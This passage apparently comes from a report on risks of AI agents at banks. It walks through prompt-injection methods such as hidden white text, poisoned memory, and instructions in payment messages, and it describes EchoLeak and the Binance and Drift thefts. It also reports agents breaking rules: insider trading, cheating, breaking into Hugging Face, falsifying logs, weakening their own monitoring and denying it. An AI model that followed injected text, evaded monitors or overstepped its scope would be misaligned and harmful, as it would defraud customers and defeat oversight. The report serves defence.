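|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 98.7% | 72.0% | 26.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 97.3% | 56.2% | 41.1% |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | 89.3% | 53.7% | 35.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 95.3% | 50.7% | 44.7% |

Chen and colleagues kept only tasks on which a weaker agent had already caused the harm, so these figures do not show that agents cause harm in half of their everyday work. Human reviewers also judged 4 of 25 sampled tasks invalid, for instance because the harm test was wrong. The results do show that completing a task is poor evidence of doing it safely, since Claude Opus 4.8 completed the most tasks and also caused harm most often.

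*CI-Work* (April 2026), a benchmark of office work by Wenjie Fu and colleagues, found disclosure violation rates from 15.8% for DeepSeek-R1 to 50.9% for Grok-3. Leaks were more common where models passed on more of the information the task needed. Instructing an agent to be thorough may therefore make leaks more likely.

In October, Guo and colleagues tested newer models on 936 tasks using simulated email, calendars, customer databases and other applications. No instruction requests protected information, but the instructions encourage oversharing, for example by requesting a briefing that readers can understand without other documents. On the first run, Claude Opus 5 had the lowest share of tasks with a leak, at 32.5%, and Gemini 3.8 Flash had the highest, at 94.4%. Gemini 3.8 Flash completed 99% of its tasks.

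These rates are also too high to apply to everyday work, because the researchers kept only tasks on which another agent had leaked data, and they didn't give the agents the relevant privacy rules, which a careful bank would provide. The differences between types of data are more useful. On average, the agents leaked 17.1% of the protected credit card details but 84.7% of the personal preferences, so a bank that tests its agent only with card numbers would miss most of the leaks.

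OpenAI found its newer model, GPT-6 Astra, significantly less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to take potentially destructive actions in realistic workplace tests, such as losing data or making unauthorised transactions. But Guo and colleagues found that GPT-6 Astra leaked in 36.9% of tasks with one surrounding program and 45.0% with another. A bank therefore needs to test the whole agent, with the program and tools it will use, as well as the model.

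## Harm when outsiders manipulate the agent

An outsider can get an agent to act for them without stealing a password or breaking any software, because agents act on text, and much of the text a bank's agent reads comes from customers, suppliers and strangers. In a prompt injection, an outsider puts an instruction in that text, and the agent carries it out using the permissions the bank gave it. Attackers can also plant false information in an agent's memory, tamper with its tools or steal its credentials.

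### One uploaded document

Suppose the bank's filing agent can open the records of 1.2 million customers and send email. A mortgage applicant uploads a bank statement to which they have added, in white text on a white background, a request to send other customers' account details to a given email address.

The bank's virus scanner lets the file through because it contains only text and no harmful code. A clerk who opened it would see a normal statement. But the program around the model extracts all the text, whatever its colour, and adds it to the model's input alongside the bank's own instructions. Usually the model will then file the statement, but if it treats the hidden request as part of its job, it will search the customer database instead.

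The database returns the records because the agent is authorized to read them, and the email system sends the message because the agent is authorized to send it. The agent then files the statement in the right folder. No check has failed, and the log shows only permitted requests.

*Security Risks in Agentic AI for Finance* (2026), by the industry body European Financial Services Round Table (EFR), describes a variant in which an invoice attachment carries hidden instructions to delete audit logs after processing. The bank would then also lose the evidence of what its agent had done.

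An attacker can leave an instruction in plain sight, such as on page 40 of a contract, if nobody reads the contract before the agent does. Attackers can also use payment messages. A European bank transfer has room for a message of up to 140 characters, so a stranger can send a customer one cent with an instruction for an agent that reads the customer's transactions.

### Why the model can't reliably separate data from instructions

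A language model receives its input as one long sequence of words and word fragments. Developers put markers around the bank's instructions, the employee's request and the document, and they train the model to give the bank's instructions priority. This works most of the time. But the model only learns a tendency from the training examples. Nothing inside it enforces the priority, so an attacker can look for wording that the examples didn't cover.

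Databases once had a similar problem. Attackers typed database commands into website forms, and badly written software ran them. Programmers largely solved this by sending the software's own command and the visitor's input to the database separately, so the database never interprets the input as a command.

An ordinary language model does not separate instructions from data, because the same calculation processes everything it reads. A bank could not simply tell its agent to ignore every request in a document, because the agent is useful when what it reads affects what it does. For example, if a customer's letter asks for statements to go to a new address, the agent should pass the request to the team that handles address changes. Some newer designs partly separate instructions from data by preventing the model that reads untrusted text from choosing actions.

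Such attacks get past permission checks in a way that predates language models. In 1988 the programmer Norm Hardy described a compiler, a program that turns source code into working software, that had permission to write in the directory where a computer company kept its billing records. A user with no right to change the billing file could name it as the place for the compiler's output, and the compiler would overwrite it. Hardy called the compiler a "confused deputy", meaning a trusted program that uses its authority for someone else.

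Similarly, the filing agent can read other customers' records even though the applicant can't. Running the agent on an employee's account wouldn't solve this, since the employee also has rights that the applicant lacks.

### Three conditions for data theft

In June 2025 the programmer Simon Willison coined the term "lethal trifecta" for three conditions that together let an attacker steal data through an agent: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to send data out. The filing agent meets all three because it can access the customer database, reads uploaded documents and can send email. The bank can prevent this kind of theft by completely removing any one of the three.

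It is difficult to completely remove an agent's ability to send data out or its exposure to text written by outsiders. A bank that takes away the email tool may overlook that the agent's web search sends each query to an outside server, or that the agent can display an image from an outside web address with customer data written into the address. If the agent can read only internal files, the bank may forget that staff save strangers' emails among them.

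EchoLeak, an attack that the security company Aim Security published in June 2025, combined all three conditions in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that searches a worker's emails, files and chats. The attacker only had to send the worker an email. When the worker later asked Copilot about a related subject, Copilot retrieved the email along with internal documents. Hidden instructions in the email led Copilot to write internal information into the address of an image. The worker's browser then requested the image, which sent the information to the attacker without the worker clicking on anything.

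Microsoft already had a filter for injected instructions and restrictions on outside links and images, but the researchers bypassed each one. Microsoft fixed the flaw before publication and reported no affected customers. EchoLeak is good evidence that a widely used office assistant could leak data in this way, but not that criminals were exploiting it.

Security specialists now treat the method as standard. This year MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' techniques, added an entry called "AI-Enabled Exfiltration", according to Lupa.cz's *Váš firemní chatbot může pracovat pro hackery*. The entry describes an attacker who puts an instruction in content that an agent processes, so that the agent sends data out through its own connections to company tools.

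Willison's conditions apply only to data theft. An outsider can get an agent to delete audit logs even if it has no outside channel, as long as it reads untrusted content and has permission to delete the logs. In another of the EFR's examples, an outsider manipulates a customer-service agent that has a refund tool into making a large transfer to an external account. That agent might have no access to private data.

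### Poisoned memory

Many agents keep notes between runs to avoid repeating work. An attacker who gets a false statement into those notes can affect much later runs. For example, a payments agent might read a letter in March that appears to come from a supplier and note that the supplier has changed banks. In June, the agent could use those notes to prepare a payment to the attacker's account.

This is harder to detect than an ordinary injection. By June the letter may be in an archive, and deleting it would not correct the note. The false statement is also now in the agent's own records, which the agent is likely to treat as more reliable than a stranger's letter. A bank can trace the problem only if it records where each note came from.

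The EFR warns that agents may treat stored decisions as authoritative and base later decisions on them, so one corrupted entry can corrupt later ones. In one of its examples, a credit agent compares new cases with its past rejections and settles into a narrow pattern. This can happen without an attacker, but an attacker could also start it by planting a few false rejections. Memory can also leak, as in another EFR example where a flaw in an open-source memory library gives access to other customers' sessions.

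### Compromised tools

Outside suppliers often provide the tool descriptions that the model receives on every run. An attacker who can change a description can therefore get text to the model without having to place a document in the bank's systems and hope that the agent opens it.

The attacker can also change the tool's code without changing its description. A currency converter might return correct rates but send a copy of every request to another server. The model would be working correctly, so a bank that examined only the model's output would not detect the leak. The tool could also return false results. The EFR describes an insurer that relies on an outside identity-verification agent that attackers have compromised. The insurer accepts invented customers and pays their fraudulent claims.

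### Stolen credentials

An attacker who has an agent's credential can use the agent's access directly. In August 2025, attackers used stolen tokens belonging to Drift, Salesloft's AI chat agent, which businesses put on their websites to talk to potential buyers. Many of those businesses had connected Drift to their accounts at Salesforce, which stores customer records for other companies. The tokens let Drift enter these accounts without a password.

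From 8 August the attackers used the tokens to copy large amounts of data out of Salesforce accounts, according to Google's threat researchers. They then searched this data for passwords and cloud keys that would give access to other systems. Google estimated that more than 700 organisations were potentially affected. They included security companies such as Cloudflare and Palo Alto Networks. Salesloft and Salesforce cancelled the tokens on 20 August.

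The attackers did not need to interact with the chat agent, so a model that resisted every prompt injection would have made no difference. Short-lived credentials would have given them less time. A firm that connects an outside agent to its customer records also depends on how well the supplier guards its tokens. The supplier may hold tokens for hundreds of other firms, which makes it a much more attractive target than any one of them.

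### The Binance theft

In October 2026, thieves stole about $6.3 billion from Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange, partly through one of its own AI tools. Greig (2026) reported in *FBI blames N. Korea's TraderTraitor for Binance theft* that the FBI and the US Secret Service blamed a North Korean group called TraderTraitor. North Korea rejects the accusation.

*It Turns Out Binance's $6 Billion Hack Happened Because Its Employees Were Vibe Coding* (Landymore, 2026) traces the preparations for the hack to June, when an engineer on the team that runs Binance's wallets, the systems that hold its cryptocurrency, wanted to install an AI coding tool. The engineer clicked on a malicious advertisement and downloaded a tampered copy of Homebrew, a common program for installing software. Binance noticed, replaced the computer and changed the credentials, but the attackers had learned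 who worked on the wallet team. This episode matters less than the headline suggests, because Binance had contained the infection and the attackers needed a new way in.

They found one in September by posing as recruiters. A second engineer, who was looking for a job, went through two interviews with a fake company and downloaded a coding assignment that contained malware. Binance's security tools did not detect the malware, according to ITPro's *Fake interviews, compromised laptops, and dodgy software packages*.

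On 20 October the attackers used this engineer's computer and an internal AI tool to take control of two other engineers' devices. On one of them they found a permission to deploy containers, which are software packages that run on a company's servers. Nine days later they used stolen credentials to deploy a container and run the script that emptied the wallets. This sequence comes from The Block's *Binance says hackers used fake job interview, internal AI tool* (2026). ITPro and The National's *Binance says fake job interviews and internal AI tool used* (2026) instead report that the attackers took over the engineers' wallets on 20 October. The Block's version is more plausible, because attackers who already controlled the wallets would hardly have needed to look for a deployment permission.

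These accounts don't make clear how the attackers used the AI tool. Binance wrote of "compromised internal AI tooling", and ITPro mentions a flaw in the tool. The attackers may have injected instructions, or they may have used the tool from a computer that was already logged in. In the second case, the model could have worked as intended, and the fault would be that a tool on one engineer's computer could reach other people's computers.

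Ori Segal, the chief executive of the security company Cybore, argues in The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* that the victim's AI tool was the only new element in the attack. The other steps were a poisoned installer, a fake recruiter, a malicious file, reused credentials and a deployment permission that was too broad. "None of it required a model," he said. This seems right, and it makes the tool's importance hard to judge, because attackers who had controlled an engineer's computer for weeks might well have reached the other two machines without the tool.

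Segal also calls this the first large publicly known incident to raise the question of what hackers can do with companies' AI tools. The Drift theft raised a similar question a year earlier, although those attackers used only the chat agent's tokens.

The wallets became confused deputies. Goncalo Magalhaes of the security company Immunefi pointed out in The National's *Binance hack shows AI could make crypto attacks 'more dangerous', analysts warn* (2026) that no secret keys leaked and that Binance's own systems signed the withdrawals. He said that once attackers control software that has permission to sign, it hardly matters whether the key is safe.

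Binance has frozen or intercepted about $2.85 billion, or 45% of the $6.3 billion stolen, and is covering customers' losses. Partners froze most of the $2.85 billion within a day, according to Help Net Security's *FBI pins $6.3 billion Binance crypto heist on North Korea* (2026). Copied customer records would be harder to contain because nobody can freeze them.

### How often attacks succeed

Real cases don't show how often attacks succeed, because failed attacks rarely become public. Researchers therefore attack agents in simulated settings. AgentDojo, a set of tests that Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2024, includes a simulated bank account. The bank tests pair each of 16 ordinary tasks, such as paying a bill, with each of nine attacker goals, such as sending money to the attacker, for a total of 144 test cases. An attack succeeds if the agent carries out the attacker's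 goal.

A standard attack worked on GPT-4o, then OpenAI's main model, in 58% of cases across the banking tests and three other settings. A detector for injected instructions cut this to 8%, but it raised so many false alarms that the agent completed only 41% of ordinary tasks when no attack was under way, down from 69%. These rates are too old to describe current models, though the trade-off between blocking attacks and completing ordinary tasks remains.

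*FinVault* (Yang and colleagues, 2026) covers more of the financial sector, with 31 scenarios from areas such as personal credit, mortgages, insurance and securities. The researchers built 107 vulnerabilities into these scenarios and tried eight attack techniques on each vulnerability, for 856 attack samples. Of these, 214 use prompt injection and 428 use jailbreaking, in which a user writes prompts that get a model to break its rules. The other 214 use attacks adapted to finance. Another 107 samples are legitimate requests, which test whether a defence blocks them by mistake.

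Some of the weaknesses have little to do with instructions hidden in data. *FinHarness* (2026), which uses the same tests, lists document fabrication among the four families of attack. An agent that never followed instructions in a document could still approve a loan because of a forged payslip, just as a clerk could.

Test sets of this size can reveal a weak agent but are too small to prove that an agent is safe enough. If none of n independent attempts succeeds, the true attack success rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. An agent that resisted all 214 prompt injections could therefore have a true attack success rate of about 1.4%. At that rate, an attacker who made 100 independent attempts would have about a 75% chance of succeeding at least once.

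The same calculation applies to false alarms. A filter that passed all 107 legitimate requests in a test could still wrongly stop up to 2.8% of legitimate documents, or about 55 a day for the filing agent. A bank can estimate this rate more precisely by testing the filter on thousands of its own documents. The Financial Stability Board's June draft also advises firms to include AI-related cyber scenarios in their tests and exercises.

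### Why a low rate per attempt is still high

The formula for accidental errors over a long run also gives an attacker's chance of succeeding at least once in n independent attempts, where p is the chance that a single attempt succeeds. But an attacker can choose n. Sending another email takes almost no money or effort, and one success may be enough to cause harm.

In November 2025, Anthropic published test results alongside its model Claude Opus 4.5. The security company Gray Swan had attacked the model with strong prompt injections and measured how often at least one of 1, 10 or 100 attempts succeeded. The last column below shows what the formula predicts from the success rate for a single attempt.

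| Attempts | Measured success | Prediction if attempts were independent |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 33.6% | 38.2% |
| 100 | 63.0% | 99.2% |

The measured success rate rises more slowly with repeated attempts than the formula predicts, probably because successful attacks cluster in the easier situations, much as accidental errors cluster in certain tasks. Even so, against one model, only 5% of single attempts succeeded, but attackers who could try 100 times succeeded in nearly two thirds of cases. Newer models may have lower rates, and Gray Swan's attacks were stronger than most that a bank would face.

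Real attackers have some advantages over testers. They can pick the bank's weakest agent, and wording that manipulates one bank's agent may work at every bank that uses the same model. They can also practise on their own copy of a commercial model, where no bank will see their failed attempts.

Even a very low success rate for injections can matter when the possible loss is large. The earlier filing agent example assumed a 0.5% yearly chance of a full leak. If one injection in 100 succeeded and each success led to a full leak, one attempt every two years would produce that risk. An agent that reads 2,000 outside documents a day would probably receive far more attempts.

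How many times attackers try also depends on what happens when an attempt fails. A mortgage applicant has given the bank a name and proof of identity, so if the bank notices the hidden text, it can close the application and call the police. Someone who emails from disposable addresses risks almost nothing. A bank that ignores failed injections because they did no harm lets the attacker keep trying until one works.

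## Harm when the agent knowingly exceeds its limits

An agent can also do harm by knowingly breaking a rule to complete its task, even when nobody has attacked it and it has not misunderstood anything. The Financial Stability Board's June draft covers such breaches with the word "intentionally".

### What "intentionally" can mean

A bank can call a breach "knowing" without deciding whether machines have intentions, because it can check the text the agent received, the reasoning it wrote and the tool calls it made. In this sense, a breach is knowing if the limit was in the agent's input, the agent's reasoning applied that limit to the action in question, and the agent went ahead in pursuit of a goal.

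Suppose the filing agent is allowed to open only the folders of customers whose documents arrived that day. If it opens another customer's folder because it confused two similar account numbers, that is a mistake. If it first writes that the folder isn't on today's list but may contain a missing form, and then opens it, it is knowingly exceeding its limits. The tool call is identical in both cases, so a bank that logs only tool calls can't tell them apart.

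An agent's written reasoning is imperfect evidence of why it acted, because it can omit the actual causes of its behaviour (Vaid, 2026, *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*). An agent that writes down a rule and then breaks it has almost certainly registered the rule, but one that never mentions the rule may have registered it too. Asking the agent afterwards helps even less. When testers asked leading models whether they had cheated, the models called their behaviour wrong less than half the time, according to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*.

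### From a simulated trader to current models

In 2023 Jérémy Scheurer, Mikita Balesni and Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, published a well-known early demonstration of an agent knowingly exceeding its limits, *Large Language Models can Strategically Deceive their Users when Put Under Pressure*. They had OpenAI's GPT-4 play a stock trader at an invented company that badly needed better results. The model was told that management disapproved of insider trading, and it later received a tip about an unannounced merger. It traded on the tip and hid the real reason from its manager, although nobody had instructed it to do either.

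This was one artificial scenario designed to put the model under pressure, and GPT-4 is now a very old model. But newer models still break rules they have recognised. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks and counted it as cheating when a model left the stated scope or took an explicitly prohibited action. All five cheated without being prompted to. According to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*, GPT-5.6 Sol raised concerns about prohibited actions and then carried them out, while Claude Mythos Preview recognised the rules but made exceptions for itself.

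### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The test required each agent to break into a practice program through one specified flaw, but some tasks were impossible by mistake because the flaw could not be used to break in.

OpenAI meant the agents to work in isolation. METR, which evaluates AI models, investigated their behavior with a researcher from Redwood Research. The resulting *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had discovered a way to exchange messages, and that about 700 of these went on to attack Hugging Face. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI did not know at the time that its agents were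 hacking Hugging Face.

Most of the agents were looking for information about the program that would score their work. METR had an AI model classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour. It classified 97 as interested in the scorer and 21 as wanting to help other agents. Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the correct answers, but they assumed that the scorer would read their logs and reject any answer they had not reached through the specified flaw. OpenAI ran no such check, so the agents could have earned full marks by submitting the answers they already had.

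The records fit the definition of a knowing breach. One agent wrote that the user "only authorizes target server". Another noted that the attack was outside the intended scope, then wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

A few agents held back. One decided not to take part. Another went on using stolen credentials but avoided restarting or deleting Hugging Face's machines. When an agent asked the group whether to email a real researcher for access to some data, another agent vetoed the idea, and the first complied. No agent alerted a person, and METR found at most six that considered it.

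METR also found that agents had falsified the recorded output of tool calls in about 7% of the transcripts. These were all small tests, and the agents reasoned about fooling the scorer rather than people. Such falsification is still a concern for a bank, which needs an accurate record to tell a mistake from a knowing breach.

METR's investigators spent six days at OpenAI, relied heavily on AI models to read the transcripts, and could not run the model that was mainly responsible. They used samples of only 10 to 30 transcripts to check whether agents recognised the breach. OpenAI could also redact the report. On the forum LessWrong, a reader of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* argued that nobody should call such a report independent. The objection is fair, but it applies more to the report's omissions, such as the agents' later intrusions into OpenAI's own systems, than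 to its contents, since OpenAI had little reason to want the quotations above published.

The figure of 700 out of 1,200 is not a reliable estimate for ordinary agents at a bank. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, and most never joined the exchange of messages. Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* suggests that the agents that found it were probably already looking for ways to cheat. The test also required them to hack something. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, the model that primarily drove the attack was an internal research prototype that the company did not intend to release.

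### The Medicare portal and the weakened monitors

*Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026) reports that an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, in June, and that the Australian government did not find out until September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". The breach shows that an agent can enter an outside organisation's systems without permission, but not that it did so knowingly, because an agent can gain unauthorised access without first having registered a limit.

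Two cases that OpenAI described in October are closer to what a bank might face. Agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring, and one then falsely denied doing so, as ABC News (2026) reported in *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*. OpenAI said this could be "benign" over-persistence, meaning the agents had pushed too hard to finish their work, but that it had no satisfying explanation.

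If the agents read the instructions as permission, this was closer to a mistake than to a knowing breach. The false denial is only weak evidence of a knowing breach, because models also give wrong accounts of honest errors. Either way, the risk for a bank is that an agent able to change its own monitoring may do so while carrying out an ordinary request, which makes its later actions harder to see.

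Earlier evidence on whether agents evade monitoring was more reassuring. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* includes 25 cases that combined overreach with deception. In five, the agent took steps that could have fooled a user even on closer review. But no agent took effective steps to disable monitors or erase evidence from its logs, so routine monitoring could have caught all 25 cases.

### Why agents do this

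One proposed cause is training that rewards finishing the task. Developers train agents partly by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many tasks and a program or another model scores each attempt. Training then makes behaviour that scored highly more likely. If the score measures only whether the agent finished, an attempt that finished but broke a rule still counts as a success.

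Suppose honest work on a task passes 60% of the time, and a forbidden shortcut passes 95% of the time unless the grader catches it and gives it zero. If the grader catches it with probability c, the shortcut scores 0.95 × (1 − c) on average, which is more than the 0.6 for honest work whenever c is below about 37%. On an impossible task, honest work scores nothing, so the shortcut does better even if the grader catches it 99% of the time. A model is therefore especially likely to learn to cheat from impossible tasks.

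Stricter grading during training can backfire. Vaid cites a 2025 experiment by Baker and colleagues in which a monitor read the agents' reasoning, and the monitor's verdict counted toward their training score. Under strong training pressure, the agents kept cheating but wrote reasoning that concealed it.

Researchers call it reward hacking when an agent earns a passing score by exploiting flaws in how its work is graded. This can also happen after training, because a bank sets its own targets. For example, it might judge a reconciliation agent by how many payments remain unmatched at the end of the day. The agent could reach zero by moving every unmatched payment into a holding account, even though the bank's rules forbid this. The payments would still be unmatched, but the bank might not notice until an auditor checked the account.

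Instructions can also conflict. A manager may tell an agent to complete every loan file by five o'clock and never to open personnel records. If one file needs a salary that appears only in those records, the agent has to choose which instruction to follow, unless the bank has said which takes priority. This is probably the easiest cause to remove, since the bank can state the priority and accept "I could not finish this" as a valid result.

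It is hard to say how much each cause contributed to the incidents at OpenAI, because METR's investigation did not cover how the behaviour arose in training. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants AI companies to log such incidents systematically and investigate the most serious ones for this reason. The article also says that Anthropic has reported similar incidents, so the problem isn't confined to one company's training.

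### How often agents cheat

Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* (2026), which covers 25 scenarios, reports how often current models cheat. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. A bank that chose its model only by price or speed could therefore get one that cheats nearly 80 times as often as another.

These rates come from scenarios that Gray Swan designed to reveal cheating, so a bank also needs to know how often its own work puts an agent in a similar situation. The filing agent handles 500,000 documents a year. If one in 1,000 created such a situation, there would be 500 a year, and the agent would cheat in about 4 of them at a rate of 0.8%, or about 314 at 62.8%. One in 1,000 is a guess, but the bank can improve it by counting how often the agent meets a locked folder, a failed check or a task it can't complete.

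Rates measured in single agents may also understate how often agents break rules when they work together. Vaid gave agents programming problems with one faulty test, which correct code could not pass. An agent could report the fault or submit correct code that failed, but its instructions forbade it to cheat by writing code just to pass the faulty test. Among agents that ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna and worked alone, 7% cheated. Other agents could read a shared record of their teammates' work. When this record contained a cheat marked as accepted, 94% of the agents that saw it cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

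In one experiment, an AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that saw the cheat in the record still cheated. Vaid suggests that cheating may spread because an accepted cheat works as permission, or because the record gives other agents a method they would not have found alone. Both explanations can be true, since a rejected cheat gives no permission but still contains the method. A bank that blocks a forbidden action should therefore also keep the details out of the notes its other agents read, while saving them for investigators.

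Warnings from honest agents worked better, at least if they came early. With one cheater and no warning, 61 of 80 agents cheated. One warning reduced this to 12, and two warnings to 2. But when the record already showed the cheat as accepted, 82% of agents cheated despite a warning.

Even the way a firm explains its checks can affect whether agents cheat. When agents were told in a single sentence that code passing the visible tests would be accepted, 30 of 68 cheated without any example to copy, compared with 4 of 68 when that sentence was left out.

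Some models resisted, including Claude Opus 5.5, which reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw that a cheat had been accepted. Vaid warns that how models rank may depend on the setting, because Hu and colleagues found that an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, so they measure how cheating spreads better than how often it starts. Every task was a programming problem with a faulty test. The results apply fairly directly to a bank's coding agents, which regularly encounter faulty tests, but an agent that answers customers' letters may not copy another agent's shortcut as readily.

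Firms can't rely on other agents to stop the spread either. tbreak describes a study of 100 agents working on mathematical proofs, in which one agent found a way to get fake proofs past the automatic grader. The group then cleared its remaining 34 problems in 27 minutes. About 24% of the agents objected, for example by auditing the fakes or filing complaints, but they had no tools to enforce anything.

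### Comparison with a dishonest employee

Banks have long experience with employees who knowingly break rules, and the Financial Stability Board drew on it in its "synthetic employees" advice, which it later dropped. TechCentral's *FSB urges banks to rein in AI agents* (2026) reports that the advice said firms could consider adapting their personnel controls to agents. GFMA objected to the phrase "synthetic employees" in July. It accepted that some controls on agents may resemble controls on staff, but wanted firms to focus on accountability, traceability and risk-based oversight. CNA reports that the Board strengthened its recommendations on agents partly because of feedback on the draft.

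Fraud examiners look for pressure, opportunity and a rationalisation when they investigate employees, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face had close equivalents of all three: an impossible task, stolen credentials, and the argument that their peers were doing it too. The big difference is that a dishonest employee usually steals for personal gain, so an investigator can look for debts or unexplained wealth. An agent that breaks a rule to finish its task shows neither sign, and its results may look unusually good.

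Calling agents employees may also make people less careful. Fortune (2026) reported an experiment in which researchers led by Matthew Kropp of the consultancy BCG gave personnel and finance professionals a document containing errors. The researchers told some that a person had written it, some that an AI tool had, and some that a named AI "employee" had. The last group found fewer errors and felt less accountable. This is a reason to stop calling agents employees, although it doesn't show that the controls behind the phrase were bad.

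Separation of duties carries over well to AI agents. Banks have one employee prepare a large payment and another release it, so that neither can steal the money alone. This works whatever the motive, because it limits what one identity can do. But it depends on the two parties being unlikely to collude. Over 90% of the 533 agents that were exchanging messages some hours before the Hugging Face attack soon joined it. A bank that has one agent prepare payments and a second agent on the same model release them may have much less protection than it expects, especially if the two can read each other's notes. A person, or at least a different model with no shared notes, makes a better second party.

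Firms can also apply access reviews to agents. In these reviews, a manager regularly checks which permissions each employee still needs and removes the rest. This should be easier with agents, because employees may complain about losing access or see having it as a sign of status.

Banks also make some staff take two weeks' leave in a row, because a fraud that needs daily attention tends to surface when someone else does the job. The equivalent for an agent is to start a fresh run. In Vaid's experiments, after seeing a cheat accepted, 70% of agents cheated again on a new problem in the same conversation. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's written notes, the rate was 39%, close to the 32% among agents that had never seen a cheat accepted.

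Deterrence works less well on AI agents than on employees. An employee who expects to be caught will often decide against fraud, because they could lose their job, their reputation and perhaps their liberty. The agents in the OpenAI test expected the scorer to catch them, and many responded by working on ways to falsify the evidence. Some also agreed to experiments that would probably end their own runs, because the results might help the other agents. Firms therefore can't expect the threat of being shut down for breaking the rules to restrain agents like these.

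Dismissing an agent also removes only one copy of the model. A dishonest clerk's colleagues are different people with different habits, but if a bank shuts down a filing agent for opening forbidden folders, the same model may still be running the bank's coding and customer-service agents, with the same tendencies. The bank would have to replace or retrain the model everywhere it is used, and if the model came from a supplier, only the supplier may be able to retrain it.

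## Limiting what the agent can reach

A bank can limit what an agent's credentials let it access, even though it can't foresee every misreading or hidden instruction. An agent can't leak a record it can't read, whether it has made a mistake, followed an outsider's instruction or knowingly broken a rule. DIGIT reported that manipulated agents tried to access unauthorised systems in the life insurer's tests. If access controls block such an attempt, it leaves only a log entry.

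The computer scientists Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder set out the principle of least privilege in 1975. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which the Australian Signals Directorate wrote with partner agencies from the other Five Eyes countries, gives detailed official advice on applying the principle to agents.

### From a purpose to a set of permissions

The bank first writes down the agent's purpose, precisely enough that a reviewer can decide whether any logged action falls within it. "Put each document that a customer uploads into that customer's folder, under one of 12 document types" is precise enough, while "Help with customer documents" would cover almost anything. To check the wording, the bank can give two employees the same 20 logged actions and see whether they agree on which ones fall within that purpose.

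The bank uses this statement to list the data the agent needs and what the agent may do with each item. Reading, adding, overwriting, deleting and sending are separate rights. The filing agent needs to read a new document and add it to a folder. It never needs to delete a file or send an email, though an ordinary staff account would probably allow both.

This list is hard to complete in advance because an agent chooses its own steps. In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) ask how to establish least privilege for such an agent. A bank can run the agent on invented records, log every permission it uses and grant only those. The log will miss permissions needed only for rare work, such as a year-end task, and may include some used for unnecessary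 shortcuts, so someone has to compare it with the statement of purpose.

When an agent has too little access, it fails at something and staff complain, but nobody notices when it has too much, because everything works. This is a good reason to start with too little access and add more in stages, as the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend.

Counting what the list allows makes agents easier to compare. In its response to the Financial Stability Board's consultation, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which insures AI agents, suggested measuring, among other things, the number and type of financial actions an agent can start, the volume and sensitivity of the records it can access, and the outside parties it can contact. The company has a commercial interest in such measurements, but a bank can make all of them itself.

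Each agent needs its own identity, with its own keys, and a named person responsible for it. The cyber agencies advise firms to keep a register of approved agents, refuse access to any agent or key not listed in it, and regularly compare it with the agents that are running. JPMorgan Chase's *Response to Consultation*, sent to the Financial Stability Board in July 2026, also calls for each system to have an identifiable human owner. The owner should be someone who knows whether the agent still needs a permission, probably the head of the team that uses the agent. If the owner leaves and nobody takes over, the agent's access should end.

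The agent's credentials should expire when its job is done. If the stolen Drift tokens had expired after 15 minutes, the thieves would have had to keep stealing new ones. Expiry does little against an attacker who controls the machine the agent runs on, because that machine will receive the next token too.

These measures work only if the agent uses no credential but its own. The agent that deleted PocketOS's database used a long-lived token it found on the user's machine. The bank should therefore run the agent in an isolated environment that holds no other credentials and can connect only to the systems on the list. The agencies add that the agent should have no write access to logs, which would stop it from erasing its traces. Isolation can fail, as it did before the attack on Hugging Face, so the bank should have its own testers try to break out of the environment.

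An agent's permissions may no longer be appropriate a year after launch. In one of the Australian Signals Directorate's scenarios, an organisation gives a procurement agent broad access to financial systems, email and contracts, and evaluates its permissions only at the start. An attacker later compromises a low-risk tool that the agent uses, then uses the agent to change contracts and approve payments. The logs look legitimate because a trusted identity took every action.

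A regular review would compare the permissions the agent holds with those it has used, and remove most of those it has not used. When the bank revokes access, it has to cancel the main credential, any copies of it that tools hold, open sessions, and credentials that the agent has passed to other agents. Stephen T, who answered the Financial Stability Board's consultation as an individual, proposed adding tested deactivation to the guidance. A test is a good way to find any access that remains.

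### When an agent acts for someone else

An agent that works for an employee should be able to do only what the agent, the employee and the task all allow. If A, U and T are the sets of permissions that belong to the agent, the user and the task, the effective permissions are their overlap:

E = A ∩ U ∩ T

Suppose the reminder agent's identity can read all 5,000 loan folders, the employee who starts it can read 300, and the task concerns 40 borrowers. If the employee can read 35 of those borrowers' 40 folders, the agent should be able to open only those 35. It should report the other five as unavailable and not try to access them by other means.

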